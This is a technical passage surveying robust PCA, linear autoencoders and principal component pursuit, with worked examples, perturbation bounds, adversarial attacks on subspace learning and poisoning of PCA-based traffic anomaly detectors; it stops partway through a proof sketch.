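# Robust PCA and adversarially robust linear autoencoders: guarantees for low-rank reconstruction from corrupted data

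## PCA, linear autoencoders and the kinds of corruption

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard method for compressing data with many coordinates into a few numbers per data point. It finds a low-dimensional subspace close to the data and replaces each point with the nearest point in that subspace. Karl Pearson introduced the method in 1901, and Harold Hotelling independently developed and named it in the 1930s. A linear autoencoder is a neural network without nonlinear units that is trained to reproduce its input, and it learns the same subspace. Both methods minimise a sum of squared errors, which makes them sensitive to large errors in the data. Candès, Li and colleagues observed in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (2009) that a single badly corrupted entry in the data matrix can move the result arbitrarily far from the truth.

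Research on the problem has gone in two directions. Statisticians and optimisation researchers have looked for methods that remove gross errors from the training data and provably preserve its clean low-dimensional structure. Researchers in adversarial machine learning assume that an adversary can shift every input by a limited amount, and look for the reconstruction map with the smallest worst-case error.

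### PCA as a reconstruction problem

Take n data points with d coordinates each, subtract their mean, and set them side by side as the columns x₁, …, xₙ of a d × n matrix X. Choose a dimension k smaller than d. An orthogonal projector P of rank k is the matrix that sends every point to the nearest point of some k-dimensional subspace. (The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the space that its columns span.) PCA picks the projector with the least total squared error:

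minimise ‖x₁ − Px₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ − Pxₙ‖² over orthogonal projectors P of rank k.

The residual x − Px is the part of the point that the reconstruction misses. It is orthogonal to Px, so ‖x‖² = ‖Px‖² + ‖x − Px‖² by Pythagoras. Since ‖x‖² does not depend on P, minimizing the sum of squared residuals is equivalent to maximizing the sum of squared projection lengths, and so the variance captured. The subspace that solves this problem is the principal subspace. Lerman and Maunu (2018) use the identity in *An Overview of Robust Subspace Recovery* to convert between the two textbook definitions of PCA.

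The singular value decomposition (SVD) solves this problem directly. Every matrix X factors as UDVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and D is diagonal with non-negative entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the singular values. Let Uₖ hold the first k columns of U. Then P = UₖUₖᵀ is optimal, and the remaining error is the sum of σᵢ² over i > k. The columns of U, called the principal directions, are also the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, with eigenvalues σᵢ². By the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, PX is also the closest matrix to X among all matrices of rank at most k. The optimal subspace is unique if and only if σₖ > σₖ₊₁.

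A small example with d = 2 and k = 1 illustrates this. The four points (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) have mean zero. Their matrix XXᵀ has diagonal entries 10 and off-diagonal entries 8, so its eigenvalues are 18, with direction (1, 1)/√2, and 2, with direction (1, −1)/√2. The principal subspace is the line through the origin and (1, 1), and the projection P onto it is the 2 × 2 matrix with every entry ½. P maps (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), leaving a residual of (0.5, −0.5) with squared length 0.5. The other three points have the same squared error, so the total error is 2, the smaller eigenvalue, and the line captures 18 of the 20 units of variance. Projecting onto the horizontal axis would give an error of 10.

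The set of all k-dimensional subspaces is not convex, and optimization problems over such sets are usually hard. PCA is an exception because the SVD gives the global optimum. Lerman and Maunu point out that this advantage is lost when one tries to make the estimate robust.

### The linear autoencoder

A linear autoencoder has an encoder W₁, a k × d matrix that compresses x to a code W₁x of k numbers, and a decoder W₂, a d × k matrix that maps the code back. Their product W = W₂W₁ has rank at most k. Training minimises the sum of the squared distances between each xᵢ and its reconstruction Wxᵢ. The set-up does not require W to be an orthogonal projector, so W could stretch the data or project them obliquely.

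*Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) proved that the optimum is still an orthogonal projector. If XXᵀ is invertible and has distinct eigenvalues, the training error as a function of W has a single minimum, at the projector P onto the principal subspace. Every other critical point (where the gradient is zero) is a saddle, from which some direction lowers the error. Each critical point of full rank corresponds to a choice of k eigenvectors, and its error is the sum of all eigenvalues minus the chosen ones. In the example, the diagonal line gives the minimum error, 20 − 18 = 2, and the perpendicular line gives a saddle with error 20 − 2 = 18.

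Only the product W is unique, not its factors. For any invertible k × k matrix C, the decoder W₂C and the encoder C⁻¹W₁ have the same product, so the k numbers in the code need not be the principal components. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) showed that a squared penalty on the weights of both factors removes most of this freedom and recovers the individual principal directions, with some shrinkage. Baldi and Lu (2011), in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders*, warn that the error is convex in either factor when the other is fixed, but not in the two together. The absence of bad local minima is proved for squared error and does not automatically carry over to other losses or constrained weights.

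Several variations do not change the optimum. Bias terms in the network amount to subtracting the mean from the data. Baldi, in *Linear Learning*, showed that extra linear layers leave the best overall map the same, with k set by the narrowest layer. Hart, Chung and Chung (2025), in *A Paired Autoencoder Framework for Inverse Problems via Bayes Risk Minimization*, treat the data as draws from a distribution and minimise the expected squared error. The solution depends only on the distribution's second moments and is again a projector of the form UₖUₖᵀ.

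The condition that XXᵀ be invertible always fails when there are fewer samples than coordinates. Baldi and Hornik considered the condition harmless because a little noise in the data makes it true, but this requires at least as many samples as coordinates. When the condition fails, other maps can match the projector on the training data yet respond very differently to a disturbed input. Suppose the only training points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The projector onto the diagonal reconstructs both perfectly, and so does the map that copies the first coordinate into both outputs. If a new input is off by δ in its first coordinate, the projector's output moves by δ/√2, and the copying map's output moves by √2·δ, twice as far.

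### Five norms

A norm measures the size of a vector or a matrix, and the choice of norm determines which errors count as small. The values below are for the 2 × 4 matrix X from the four-point example.

- ℓ1 norm: the sum of the absolute values of the entries (12).
- ℓ2 norm: the square root of the sum of their squares, which for a matrix also goes by the name Frobenius norm (√20, about 4.47).
- ℓ∞ norm: the largest absolute value of any entry (2).
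- Operator norm: the largest singular value, which is the most by which the matrix can lengthen a vector (√18, about 4.24).
- Nuclear norm: the sum of the singular values (√18 + √2, about 5.66).

For a vector x, ‖x‖ means the ℓ2 norm. The nuclear and ℓ1 norms are convex substitutes for the rank of a matrix and the number of its nonzero entries, which are both hard to minimise. Principal component pursuit, the best-known method for data with corrupted entries, minimises a weighted sum of the two norms.

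*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) generalises the operator norm by measuring the disturbance of the input in the q-norm and the resulting movement of Px in the ℓ2 norm. The largest possible ratio of movement to disturbance is the q→2 operator norm of P, which the paper calls the robustness parameter κ. With q = 2, κ equals 1 for every nonzero projector. With q = ∞, it can lie anywhere from 1 to √d. The diagonal line of the example reaches the maximum for d = 2, √2, because shifting both coordinates by the same amount moves a point along the line.

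### Four kinds of corruption

| Corruption | Who chooses it | When it enters | What is unbounded | What is limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few entries grossly wrong (sparse corruption) | In the best-known theorem, chance picks the places; the values are arbitrary | Training | The size of each error | The share of wrong entries |
| A few samples grossly wrong (outlying samples) | An arbitrary second source, or an adversary who has inspected the data | Training | The position of each wrong sample | The share ε of wrong samples |
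| Every training sample slightly wrong | An adversary, or rounding and measurement error | Training | The number of samples affected | The size of each change, at most δ in a stated norm |
| Every new input slightly wrong | An adversary who knows the map and the input | Test time, after learning | The number of inputs affected | The size of each change, at most δ in a stated norm |

Candès and colleagues model sparse corruption by writing the observed matrix as M = L₀ + S₀, where L₀ has low rank and most entries of S₀ are zero. The positions of the nonzero entries are unknown. Typical causes of such corruption are occluded pixels, failed sensors and tampered ratings.

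The strictest common model for outlying samples is strong contamination, which *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) defines as follows. An adversary draws n samples from the true distribution, inspects them, and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The adversary can therefore delete the most informative samples as well as insert misleading ones. In an older and milder model, named after Tukey and Huber, each sample comes from some arbitrary other distribution with probability ε.

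A small fraction of wrong entries can corrupt most of the samples, so wrong entries are not a mild case of wrong samples. If each entry is wrong independently with probability ε, a sample with d entries contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵈ. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) gives the example of ε = 5%, where 51% of samples contain an error if each has 14 entries, and 97% do if each has 70. A method that needs half of the samples to be entirely clean can't be relied on in either case.

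Robustness to sparse wrong entries does not automatically extend to wholly wrong samples either, as *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) cautions. When a whole sample is wrong, the bad entries all sit in one column, whereas the theorems for sparse corruption mostly assume that they are scattered at random. Candès and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the errors in one column exactly cancel the true column and no method can restore it.

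Small perturbations can also do harm, depending on the norm that bounds them. Suppose each coordinate can change by at most δ, which is an ℓ∞ budget. With 10,000 coordinates and δ = 0.01, the total change can have Euclidean length 1, the same as a data point of unit length. Awasthi and colleagues work in this regime, where noise can overwhelm every training sample. They also mention that such noise can arise without an adversary, since storing numbers at low precision shifts each coordinate by a small rounding error.

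When the corruption occurs at test time, the subspace is already fixed, so an adversary can affect only the reconstruction of the individual input. Baldi and Hornik note that the error for a clean new point is its distance from the principal subspace. If the point is perturbed, the error also includes whatever part of the perturbation the map passes through.

Real data can have several of these kinds of corruption at once. *Robust Principal Components by Casewise and Cellwise Weighting* (Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2024) presents a method that handles wrong entries, wrong samples and missing values together. *RANSAC Revisited* (2025) considers data with both adversarial outliers and small noise on all samples.

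### What a guarantee can promise

Theorems about these methods differ in their conclusions as much as in their assumptions. Four kinds of promise recur.

1. Exact recovery of the clean matrix: the method returns L₀ itself, entry for entry. Candès and colleagues prove this, with high probability, for sparse corruption.
2. Closeness of the subspace: the projector that the method returns is near the true one, for instance in operator norm.
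3. Captured variance: the returned subspace holds nearly as much of the clean distribution's variance as the best one. For k = 1, Diakonikolas and colleagues find a direction that captures at least a fraction 1 − O(ε log(1/ε)) of the maximum, where O(·) hides a constant factor.
4. Bounded worst-case reconstruction error: no perturbation within the budget can make the reconstruction worse than a stated amount, either for every input or on average over inputs.

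Exact recovery is impossible once an adversary has replaced whole samples, because the data contain no record of the originals. For data with outlying samples, Lerman and Maunu therefore aim to recover the subspace. Even the subspace cannot always be recovered. Suppose the two largest variances of a distribution are 1 and 0.99. The second direction captures 99% as much variance as the first but is orthogonal to it, so a method can satisfy a guarantee on variance and still miss the subspace completely. Guaranteeing that the estimated subspace is close to the true one requires a gap between the eigenvalues. The theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs no gap because its guarantee covers only the variance captured.

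A bound on worst-case error concerns the map and not the data behind it. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, define it as an expectation over inputs of a maximum over perturbations. For a linear autoencoder with clean input x and an ℓ2 budget it reads

E [ max over ‖e‖ ≤ δ of ‖W(x + e) − x‖² ].

The map's output is compared with the clean x, so a map does well if it suppresses e. Minimising this quantity over W is the min-max problem studied in the adversarial literature. Finding the true principal subspace exactly does not guarantee a small value under every norm. In the four-point example, the correct line has the largest possible κ against ℓ∞ perturbations.

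### One name for several problems

"Robust PCA" can refer to more than one row of the table. In 2018, Lerman and Maunu criticized the literature as confusing to navigate for this reason, and they reserved the name "robust subspace recovery" for the problem with outlying samples. Usage still varies. *Global convergence of the subgradient method for robust signal recovery* (2026) defines robust PCA as splitting a matrix into a low-rank and a sparse part. Diakonikolas and colleagues use the term for strong contamination, and note that "robustness" has a quite different meaning in other work under similar names. *Global Convergence of Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025) distinguishes its problem from robust PCA as Candès and colleagues define it.

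The word "adversarial" also has more than one meaning. Awasthi and colleagues use it for small perturbations at training or test time. Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues proposed "Adversarial PCA" in *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026). In their method, an adversary perturbs the code inside the autoencoder during fitting to make the encoder use few input variables. Its developers state explicitly that they do not aim for robustness to outliers.

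## How corrupted data move the subspace that PCA finds

### One distant point

Suppose 100 clean points lie on the horizontal axis, half at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), and one corrupted point lies at (0, M). The matrix XXᵀ is then diagonal, with entries 100 (the sum of the clean points' squared lengths) and M². The first principal direction is horizontal while M is below 10 and vertical once M exceeds 10. (Subtracting the mean of all 101 points first raises the threshold to √101 ≈ 10.05.) PCA therefore reconstructs all 100 clean points perfectly at M = 9.9 but maps them all to the origin at M = 10.1.

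The switch is correct under the least-squares criterion. At M = 10.1, the horizontal line would leave a squared error of 102.01, all from the corrupted point, while the vertical line leaves 100, all from the clean points. PCA therefore picks the vertical line, which lowers the error by 2.01 but loses the entire clean signal.

With n clean points of unit length, the threshold is √n, so a single point is enough however large the data set. Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For PCA that share is 1/n, which tends to zero as n grows.

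When there are more corrupted points, they can turn the first component from closer to the origin. Ten points on the vertical axis, five on each side, turn it as soon as their distance from the origin exceeds √10 ≈ 3.2. The turn can also be gradual. A single outlier at (M, M) rotates the first component towards itself by 13 degrees at M = 5 and 32 degrees at M = 10, with a limit of 45 degrees as M grows.

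### The Davis–Kahan bound

A theorem that Chandler Davis and William Kahan published in 1970 limits how far a given perturbation can turn the principal subspace. Let A be the clean matrix XXᵀ, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let Â be its corrupted version. Let θ be the largest principal angle between the two k-dimensional principal subspaces, which means the largest angle between any vector in one subspace and its projection onto the other. Its sine equals the operator norm of P̂ − P, the difference between the two projectors. In the form that *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses, the bound is

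sin θ ≤ 2‖Â − A‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁),

with the operator norm in the numerator. The angle is small if the perturbation is small compared with the eigenvalue gap.

The usual statement of the original theorem has no factor of 2, but its denominator mixes eigenvalues of the clean and corrupted matrices. In *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) proved a version that needs only the clean gap and showed by example that the factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose the clean variances along two axes are 3 and 1, and corruption changes them to just under 2 and exactly 2. The perturbation is barely more than half the clean gap, and the first principal component turns by 90 degrees.

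In the one-outlier example, the perturbation has norm M² and the gap is 100, so the bound is sin θ ≤ M²/50. This no longer limits the angle once M reaches about 7.1, although the component does not move until M passes 10. The bound is loose here because it must hold for every perturbation of a given size, and an outlier exactly perpendicular to the data is not the worst case.

Small gaps make the guarantee expensive. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, calculate that ensuring sin θ ≤ 0.01 takes a gap of about 157 times the perturbation. They derived a different bound for gaps of only a few times the perturbation. Write E for Â − A, and u₁, u₂, … for the clean eigenvectors. If the gap is at least 4‖E‖ and at most λₖ/4, then up to constants, a logarithm and a factor for the number of large eigenvalues,

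sin θ ≲ ‖E‖/λₖ + x/(λₖ − λₖ₊₁),

where x is the largest value of |uᵢᵀEuⱼ| among the leading eigenvectors. The full perturbation is now divided by the eigenvalue itself, and only x is divided by the gap. For a d × d symmetric noise matrix with independent entries of variance 1, ‖E‖ is about 2√d while x grows only like log d. Random noise therefore turns the subspace much less than the worst case suggests.

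The constants in this result are large. The first term has a factor of 24 and a logarithm, so the bound does not limit the angle unless λₖ is at least about 76 times ‖E‖. Errors in the samples also enter XXᵀ through products, so assuming independent entries is a simplification. The more serious limitation for security is that an adversary can deliberately align the perturbation with the eigenvectors to make x as large as possible.

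### An adversary with an energy budget

Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, consider an adversary that sees the whole data matrix X and adds a matrix ΔX with Frobenius norm ‖ΔX‖ ≤ η. The adversary chooses ΔX to maximise the angle θ between the subspace that PCA learns from X and the one it learns from X + ΔX. This problem is not convex, but the paper solves it in closed form.

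They began with changes of rank one, which include altering one sample, inserting one or deleting one feature. Suppose first that the clean data have rank exactly k, so that they fill the principal subspace and nothing lies outside it. The largest angle is then

θ = arcsin(η/σₖ) for η ≤ σₖ, and 90 degrees for any larger budget.

Only the smallest retained singular value matters, because the adversary attacks the weakest direction in the subspace. It uses part of its budget to shrink the data along that direction and the rest to move them along a new perpendicular one.

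The 100 horizontal points have rank one and σ₁ = 10, so a budget above 10 turns the line by 90 degrees, the same threshold as for the single outlier. With a budget of η = 5, a single outlier at height 5 has no effect, but the optimal attack turns the line by 30 degrees by moving every sample by 0.5. The points at (1, 0) go to (0.75, 0.43), and the others go to (−0.75, −0.43). All the corrupted data then lie exactly on a line at 30 degrees, and no sample stands out.

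Real data usually have some variance outside the principal subspace, and that helps the adversary. A rank-one change now achieves 90 degrees once η reaches σₖ − σₖ₊₁, since the adversary only has to lift the strongest discarded direction above the weakest retained one. Without the rank restriction, it is cheaper to lower one singular value and raise the other by the same amount until they meet, which takes a budget of (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)/√2. Below that budget, Li and colleagues proved that the best change involves only the singular directions k and k + 1. Their formula for the resulting angle simplifies to

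sin 2θ = 2η √(σₖ² + σₖ₊₁² − η²) / (σₖ² − σₖ₊₁²).

As η approaches the threshold, θ approaches 45 degrees, and at the threshold it jumps to 90.

The four-point example from the previous section has σ₁ = √18 and σ₂ = √2. In the exact solution, a budget of 1 turns its diagonal line by 15.4 degrees with a rank-one change and by 16.5 degrees with an unrestricted one. Turning the line a full 90 degrees takes a budget of 2.83 with a rank-one change and 2 with an unrestricted one. For a budget of 1, the version of Yu and colleagues' bound for changes to the data matrix gives only sin θ ≤ 1.19, which does not limit the angle because a sine never exceeds 1.

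Singular values grow with the number of samples, so a per-sample threshold is more useful. To turn the subspace by 90 degrees, the adversary must move the samples by a root-mean-square distance of (sₖ − sₖ₊₁)/√2, where sₖ is the standard deviation of the data along direction k. If the variances along directions k and k+1 are 1 and 0.99, that distance is about 0.0035.

Such a turn does little harm to reconstruction, because the two directions capture nearly the same variance. The unrestricted attack raises the squared error on the clean data by (σₖ² − σₖ₊₁²) sin²θ. For a given angle, the attacks that need the least corruption therefore add the least error. They matter more when a later step depends on the particular directions PCA selects.

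The experiments agree with the theory. Li and colleagues generated 5 × 5 matrices, set k = 3 and compared each optimal attack with the best of 100,000 random attacks of the same size. The optimal attacks produced larger angles on both rank-three and full-rank matrices. On the rank-three matrices, they also beat an earlier method that adds one adversarial sample. The rank-one and unrestricted attacks did equally well on these matrices up to η = σₖ/√2, and beyond that the unrestricted attack reached 90 degrees. Random search has a fairly good chance of finding a strong attack on a matrix with only 25 entries, so it would probably do even worse by comparison on data of realistic size.

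A second experiment predicted octane ratings from infrared-type spectra of 60 gasoline samples, measured at 401 wavelengths. The regression used four principal components and was trained on 80% of the samples. As the attack budget η grew, the regression explained less of the variance in both the training and test data. Under the unrestricted attack, the explained share dropped sharply at η = (σ₄ − σ₅)/√2, where the theory predicts the jump to 90 degrees.

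### Consequences for defence

Li and colleagues left defences to future work, but their solution already provides a kind of certificate. A defender sees only the corrupted matrix. The clean matrix differs from it by at most η, so the same formulas apply with the observed singular values. In the 30-degree attack on the 100 points, the defender observes σ₁ = 8.66 and, with η = 5, can conclude that the true line lies within 35 degrees of the learned one.

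The certificate requires a reliable value for η, and a single distant outlier can make η enormous. Filters that remove suspicious samples can handle such outliers, but they would have nothing to remove after the 30-degree attack. A few gross errors and small changes everywhere therefore need different defences. The best norm for measuring small changes also depends on the application. For changes bounded in a general q-norm, Awasthi, Chen and Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations*, found that the robustness parameter κ essentially determines the achievable error.

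Attacks on PCA were a practical concern in network security well before this theory. In 2004 Lakhina and colleagues proposed a detector that applies PCA to the traffic in a backbone network and treats large deviations from the learned subspace as anomalies. The method assumes clean training data. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested three ways of poisoning those data and found that each could substantially raise an attacker's chance of evading detection.

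In *Integrity Attack Case Study*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) describe an attacker who injects extra traffic, known as chaff, while a PCA-based detector is learning. The chaff distorts the principal components, so the detector misses a later denial-of-service attack. Replacing PCA with a more robust estimate of the subspace made the detector resilient to this poisoning.

### Sparse PCA with a built-in adversary

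Another approach is to choose a direction that retains its variance under the worst perturbation. He, Wang and Yang (2024), in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis with Non-Oblivious Adversarial Perturbations*, did this for sparse PCA, which looks for a single unit vector v with at most s nonzero coordinates. "Non-oblivious" means that the adversary chooses the perturbation E after seeing v. The problem is to

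maximise over v the minimum over ‖E‖ ≤ ρ of ‖(X + E)ᵀv‖²/n.

The method starts from clean samples and a hypothetical adversary, so it can be used to prepare for perturbations but not to repair data that are already corrupt.

He and colleagues considered two limits on the adversary. In the sample-wise case, the adversary can move each sample by at most ρ. The worst perturbation shrinks every projection xᵢᵀv towards zero by ρ, and samples whose projection is smaller than ρ in absolute value contribute nothing to the variance. In the feature-wise case, the adversary can move each feature, taken as a vector of n values, by at most ρ. The remaining variance is then (‖Xᵀv‖ − ρ‖v‖₁)²/n, if the difference in brackets is not negative. The ℓ1 norm of v acts as a penalty, which favours sparse directions.

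Both problems remain hard, because ordinary sparse PCA is already NP-hard. He and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound by mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables can take only whole-number values. They write the variance along v as Σ λⱼgⱼ², where λⱼ is now an eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix XXᵀ/n and gⱼ is the component of v along the matching eigenvector. They then divide the interval from −1 to 1 into 2N equal pieces and replace each square gⱼ² with straight segments between the division points. Integer variables select the segment. The replacement overestimates each square by at most 1/(4N²), so the computed value exceeds the true optimum by at most

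(1/(4N²)) Σ λⱼ.

With N = 3, the value in their simulations, the excess is at most 1/36 of the total variance. That can still be large relative to the optimum if the variance is spread over many directions.

The effect on the chosen direction depends on the type of budget. For Gaussian data in the limit of infinitely many samples, a sample-wise adversary does not change the best sparse direction, but this may not hold for finite data. For the two samples (1, 0) and (½, √3/2), without subtracting the mean, ordinary PCA picks the direction halfway between them. If ρ is slightly above √3/2, the adversary can erase all variance along that direction, and the robust solution points directly at one of the two samples.

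For the feature-wise adversary, He and colleagues studied Gaussian data whose covariance is the identity plus one sparse direction of extra variance λ. They supposed that this direction has a few strong coordinates, s₁ in number, and many weak ones, s₂ in number. As ρ grows, the solution passes through three stages:

- Up to the order of min(√λ, λ)·√(n/s₂), it recovers the whole direction.
- From there up to the order of min(√λ, λ)·√(n/s₁), it keeps the strong coordinates and drops the weak ones.
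- Beyond that, it recovers too little of the direction to be useful.

They also argue that their formulation tolerates larger perturbations than an efficient algorithm that Novikov analysed in 2023. The two results are not directly comparable, because Novikov's algorithm receives corrupted samples and runs in polynomial time when its tuning parameter is fixed, whereas the new theorem describes the exact solution of a hard problem and assumes that the true covariance is known.

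The simulations used 100 coordinates, five of them nonzero in the true direction, with λ = 3 and either 100 or 500 samples. He and colleagues kept the integer programmes manageable by reducing the problem to 15 coordinates and stopping the solver after 30 minutes. On average over ten data sets per setting, the match with the weak coordinates fell to near zero while the match with the strong ones stayed high until the budget became much larger.

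## Corrupted entries: recovering a low-rank matrix by convex optimisation

Principal component pursuit (PCP) is a convex programme that can often recover a low-rank matrix exactly when gross errors corrupt scattered entries, however large the errors are. It models the data matrix as M = L₀ + S₀, where L₀ is the clean low-rank matrix and S₀ is sparse. In the standard example, surveillance video, each column of M holds the pixels of one frame. A static background makes the columns of L₀ nearly identical, and people who walk through the scene change a small share of the pixels. Ordinary PCA on the recovered L₀ then gives the principal subspace of the clean data. There is no need to subtract the mean before running PCP, since a common mean adds at most one to the rank.

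### When the split is well defined

The equation M = L₀ + S₀ has twice as many unknowns as measurements, so recovery has to rely on L₀ having low rank and S₀ being sparse. Some matrices are both. For example, a matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere has rank one and a single nonzero entry, so it could be a clean low-rank matrix or a zero matrix with one error. The same ambiguity arises when S₀ has low rank, as in the first section's example, where the errors in one column cancel the true column.

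Incoherence excludes low-rank matrices that are themselves sparse. Let L₀ be an n × n matrix of rank r with the singular value decomposition UDVᵀ, where U and V have r columns each. The incoherence μ is the smallest number that satisfies two conditions:

- Every row of U and every row of V has squared length at most μr/n.
- Every entry of UVᵀ is at most √(μr)/n in absolute value.

The squared length of row i of U measures how much of the i-th coordinate axis lies in the column space of L₀. The n squared lengths sum to r and therefore average r/n, so μ is at least 1. The matrix of all ones has μ = 1, and the matrix with a single nonzero entry has μ of at least n. (Evenly spread subspaces also tend to have a large robustness parameter κ against ℓ∞ perturbations, a conflict that a later section examines.)

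### The programme and its theorem

Finding the split with the lowest rank and the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, so PCP minimises the convex substitutes from the first section, the nuclear norm (written ‖L‖∗) and the ℓ1 norm:

minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M.

Candès and colleagues proved the following theorem. Suppose that L₀ is n × n with incoherence μ, and that the m nonzero entries of S₀ occupy a set of places drawn uniformly at random. Then PCP with λ = 1/√n returns exactly L₀ and S₀, with probability at least 1 − c·n⁻¹⁰, provided that

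rank(L₀) ≤ ρᵣ·n/(μ log² n) and m ≤ ρₛ·n².

The constants c, ρᵣ and ρₛ are positive and independent of n, so the number of errors can be a fixed share of all entries, and the rank can grow almost in proportion to n. For an n₁ × n₂ matrix, the larger dimension replaces n in λ, the logarithm and the probability, the smaller one replaces the n in front of μ⁻¹, and n₁n₂ replaces n².

The theorem does not give numerical values for ρᵣ and ρₛ, so we can't use it to check whether recovery is guaranteed for a particular data set. The logarithm also limits the rank at realistic sizes. For n = 1,000, n/log² n is about 21, so even with ρᵣ = μ = 1 the theorem would cover only ranks up to about 21.

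The weight λ needs no tuning and does not depend on the rank or on the number and size of the errors. The proof works for a range of weights, and Candès and colleagues chose a simple one. They also extended the theorem to missing data. If only a random 10% of the entries are available and a small enough constant share of those are wrong, PCP still recovers all of L₀ under the same bound on the rank, with λ = 1/√(0.1n).

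### What the adversary controls

Only the places of the errors are random in this theorem. One can picture an adversary who knows L₀ and writes down a full n × n matrix of errors of any size and sign. Chance then picks the entries where these errors enter the data. The adversary cannot choose the places, or adjust the signs after seeing them. (Candès and colleagues add that their analysis also covers signs chosen after the places, if the rank stays bounded.)

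This improved on an earlier theorem by Wright, Ganesh, Rao and Ma (2009), which required both the signs of the errors and the singular vectors of L₀ to be random but allowed a slightly higher rank, of order n/log n.

If the signs of the errors are fixed in advance, no method can tolerate errors in half or more of the entries. Suppose an adversary picks another incoherent low-rank matrix L₁ and sets the error matrix to L₁ − L₀, where L₀ is the true matrix. If each entry is wrong with probability ½, the data are an even mixture of entries from L₀ and L₁, and no method can tell which one is the true matrix.

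This limit disappears if the errors have random signs. Ganesh, Wright and colleagues (2010), in *Dense Error Correction for Low-Rank Matrices via Principal Component Pursuit*, proved that PCP can then tolerate any share ρ of errors below 1, if n is large enough. The weight has to shrink as ρ grows, roughly in proportion to √((1 − ρ)/(ρn)), so choosing it requires an estimate of ρ. In their simulations with n = 1,600 and rank one, the weight from the theorem allowed reliable recovery with up to 35% of the entries corrupted, and a weight five times larger raised this to 75%. Independent random signs are a reasonable model for some sensor faults but a poor one for deliberate tampering.

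### Errors at places the adversary chooses

Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, analysed the same programme without assuming any randomness. Their condition uses two quantities. Let T be the set of matrices of the form UAᵀ + BVᵀ, each the sum of a matrix whose column space lies in that of L₀ and a matrix whose row space lies in that of L₀.

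- ξ is the largest entry that a matrix in T can have if its operator norm is at most 1. It is small if L₀ is far from sparse.
- ν is the largest operator norm of a matrix that is zero outside the corrupted places and has entries of at most 1 in absolute value. It is small if the errors do not crowd into a few rows or columns.

If ξν < 1/6, PCP recovers L₀ and S₀ exactly for a range of weights. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also proved that ξν is at least 1 when both quantities come from the same nonzero matrix, so no matrix can be both very sparse and evenly spread. This is why the two parts can be separated.

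A corollary is easier to check. Recovery is exact if

(largest number of errors in any row or column) × √(μr/n) < 1/12,

where μ only needs to satisfy the condition on the rows of U and V. The adversary can now choose places, signs and sizes freely, subject to this limit, but the limit is severe. For n = 10,000 and r = μ = 1, it allows eight errors in each row and column, or 0.08% of the entries. For n = 100 it allows none. Choosing the weight is also harder, because the valid range depends on ξ and ν, which the user does not know. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest solving the programme for many weights and looking for an interval where the solution stays the same.

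Later work relaxed the condition considerably. Deterministic guarantees now allow a fraction of errors of order 1/r in every row and column (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2020, *Bridging Convex and Nonconvex Optimization in Robust PCA*). No method can tolerate a much larger fraction when an adversary chooses which entries to corrupt. For example, let L₀ consist of r square blocks of ones along the diagonal, each with n/r rows, and zeros elsewhere. An adversary who can change a fraction 1/r of the entries in each row and column can set one block to zero, which leaves a plausible matrix of rank r − 1.

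For a matrix of fixed rank, the tolerable fraction of corrupted entries does not shrink to zero as n grows, even if an adversary chooses their positions. At high rank, the guarantee for adversarial positions is much weaker than the one for random positions. When r is of order n/log² n, a fraction of 1/r allows about log² n errors per row, whereas the theorem for random positions still allows a constant fraction of n.

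### Why it works: the dual certificate

Any competing split has the form L₀ + H and S₀ − H for some nonzero matrix H. To prove that PCP returns the right answer, one has to show that every such H raises the cost. A single matrix Q, known as a dual certificate, can prove this for all H at once. Q must be a subgradient (a generalised slope) of both terms of the cost at the true split, so that to first order one term gains at least what the other loses. In concrete terms:

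- Q = UVᵀ + W, where W has operator norm below 1 and is orthogonal to every matrix in T.
- Q equals λ wherever the error is positive and −λ wherever it is negative.
- At every clean place, Q is smaller than λ in absolute value.

If such a Q exists, and every nonzero matrix in T has a nonzero entry in at least one clean position, then the true split is the unique optimum.

Adding 1,000 to the top left entry of the 100 × 100 matrix of ones makes PCA fail, because the best rank-one fit then points within one degree of the first coordinate axis. For PCP, λ is 0.1 and every entry of UVᵀ is 0.01. Let w be the first coordinate vector minus its mean, (0.99, −0.01, …, −0.01), and let W = 0.0918·wwᵀ. Then Q is 0.1 at the corrupted entry, about 0.009 in the rest of the first row and column, and about 0.01 everywhere else. The operator norm of W is 0.09. All the conditions hold, so PCP returns the matrix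 of ones exactly.

A certificate depends on the signs and positions of the errors and on the singular vectors of L₀, but not on the size of the errors or the singular values of L₀. This calculation therefore doesn't use the number 1,000, and the theorem can allow errors of any size.

For many errors at random places, Candès and colleagues build the certificate in four steps.

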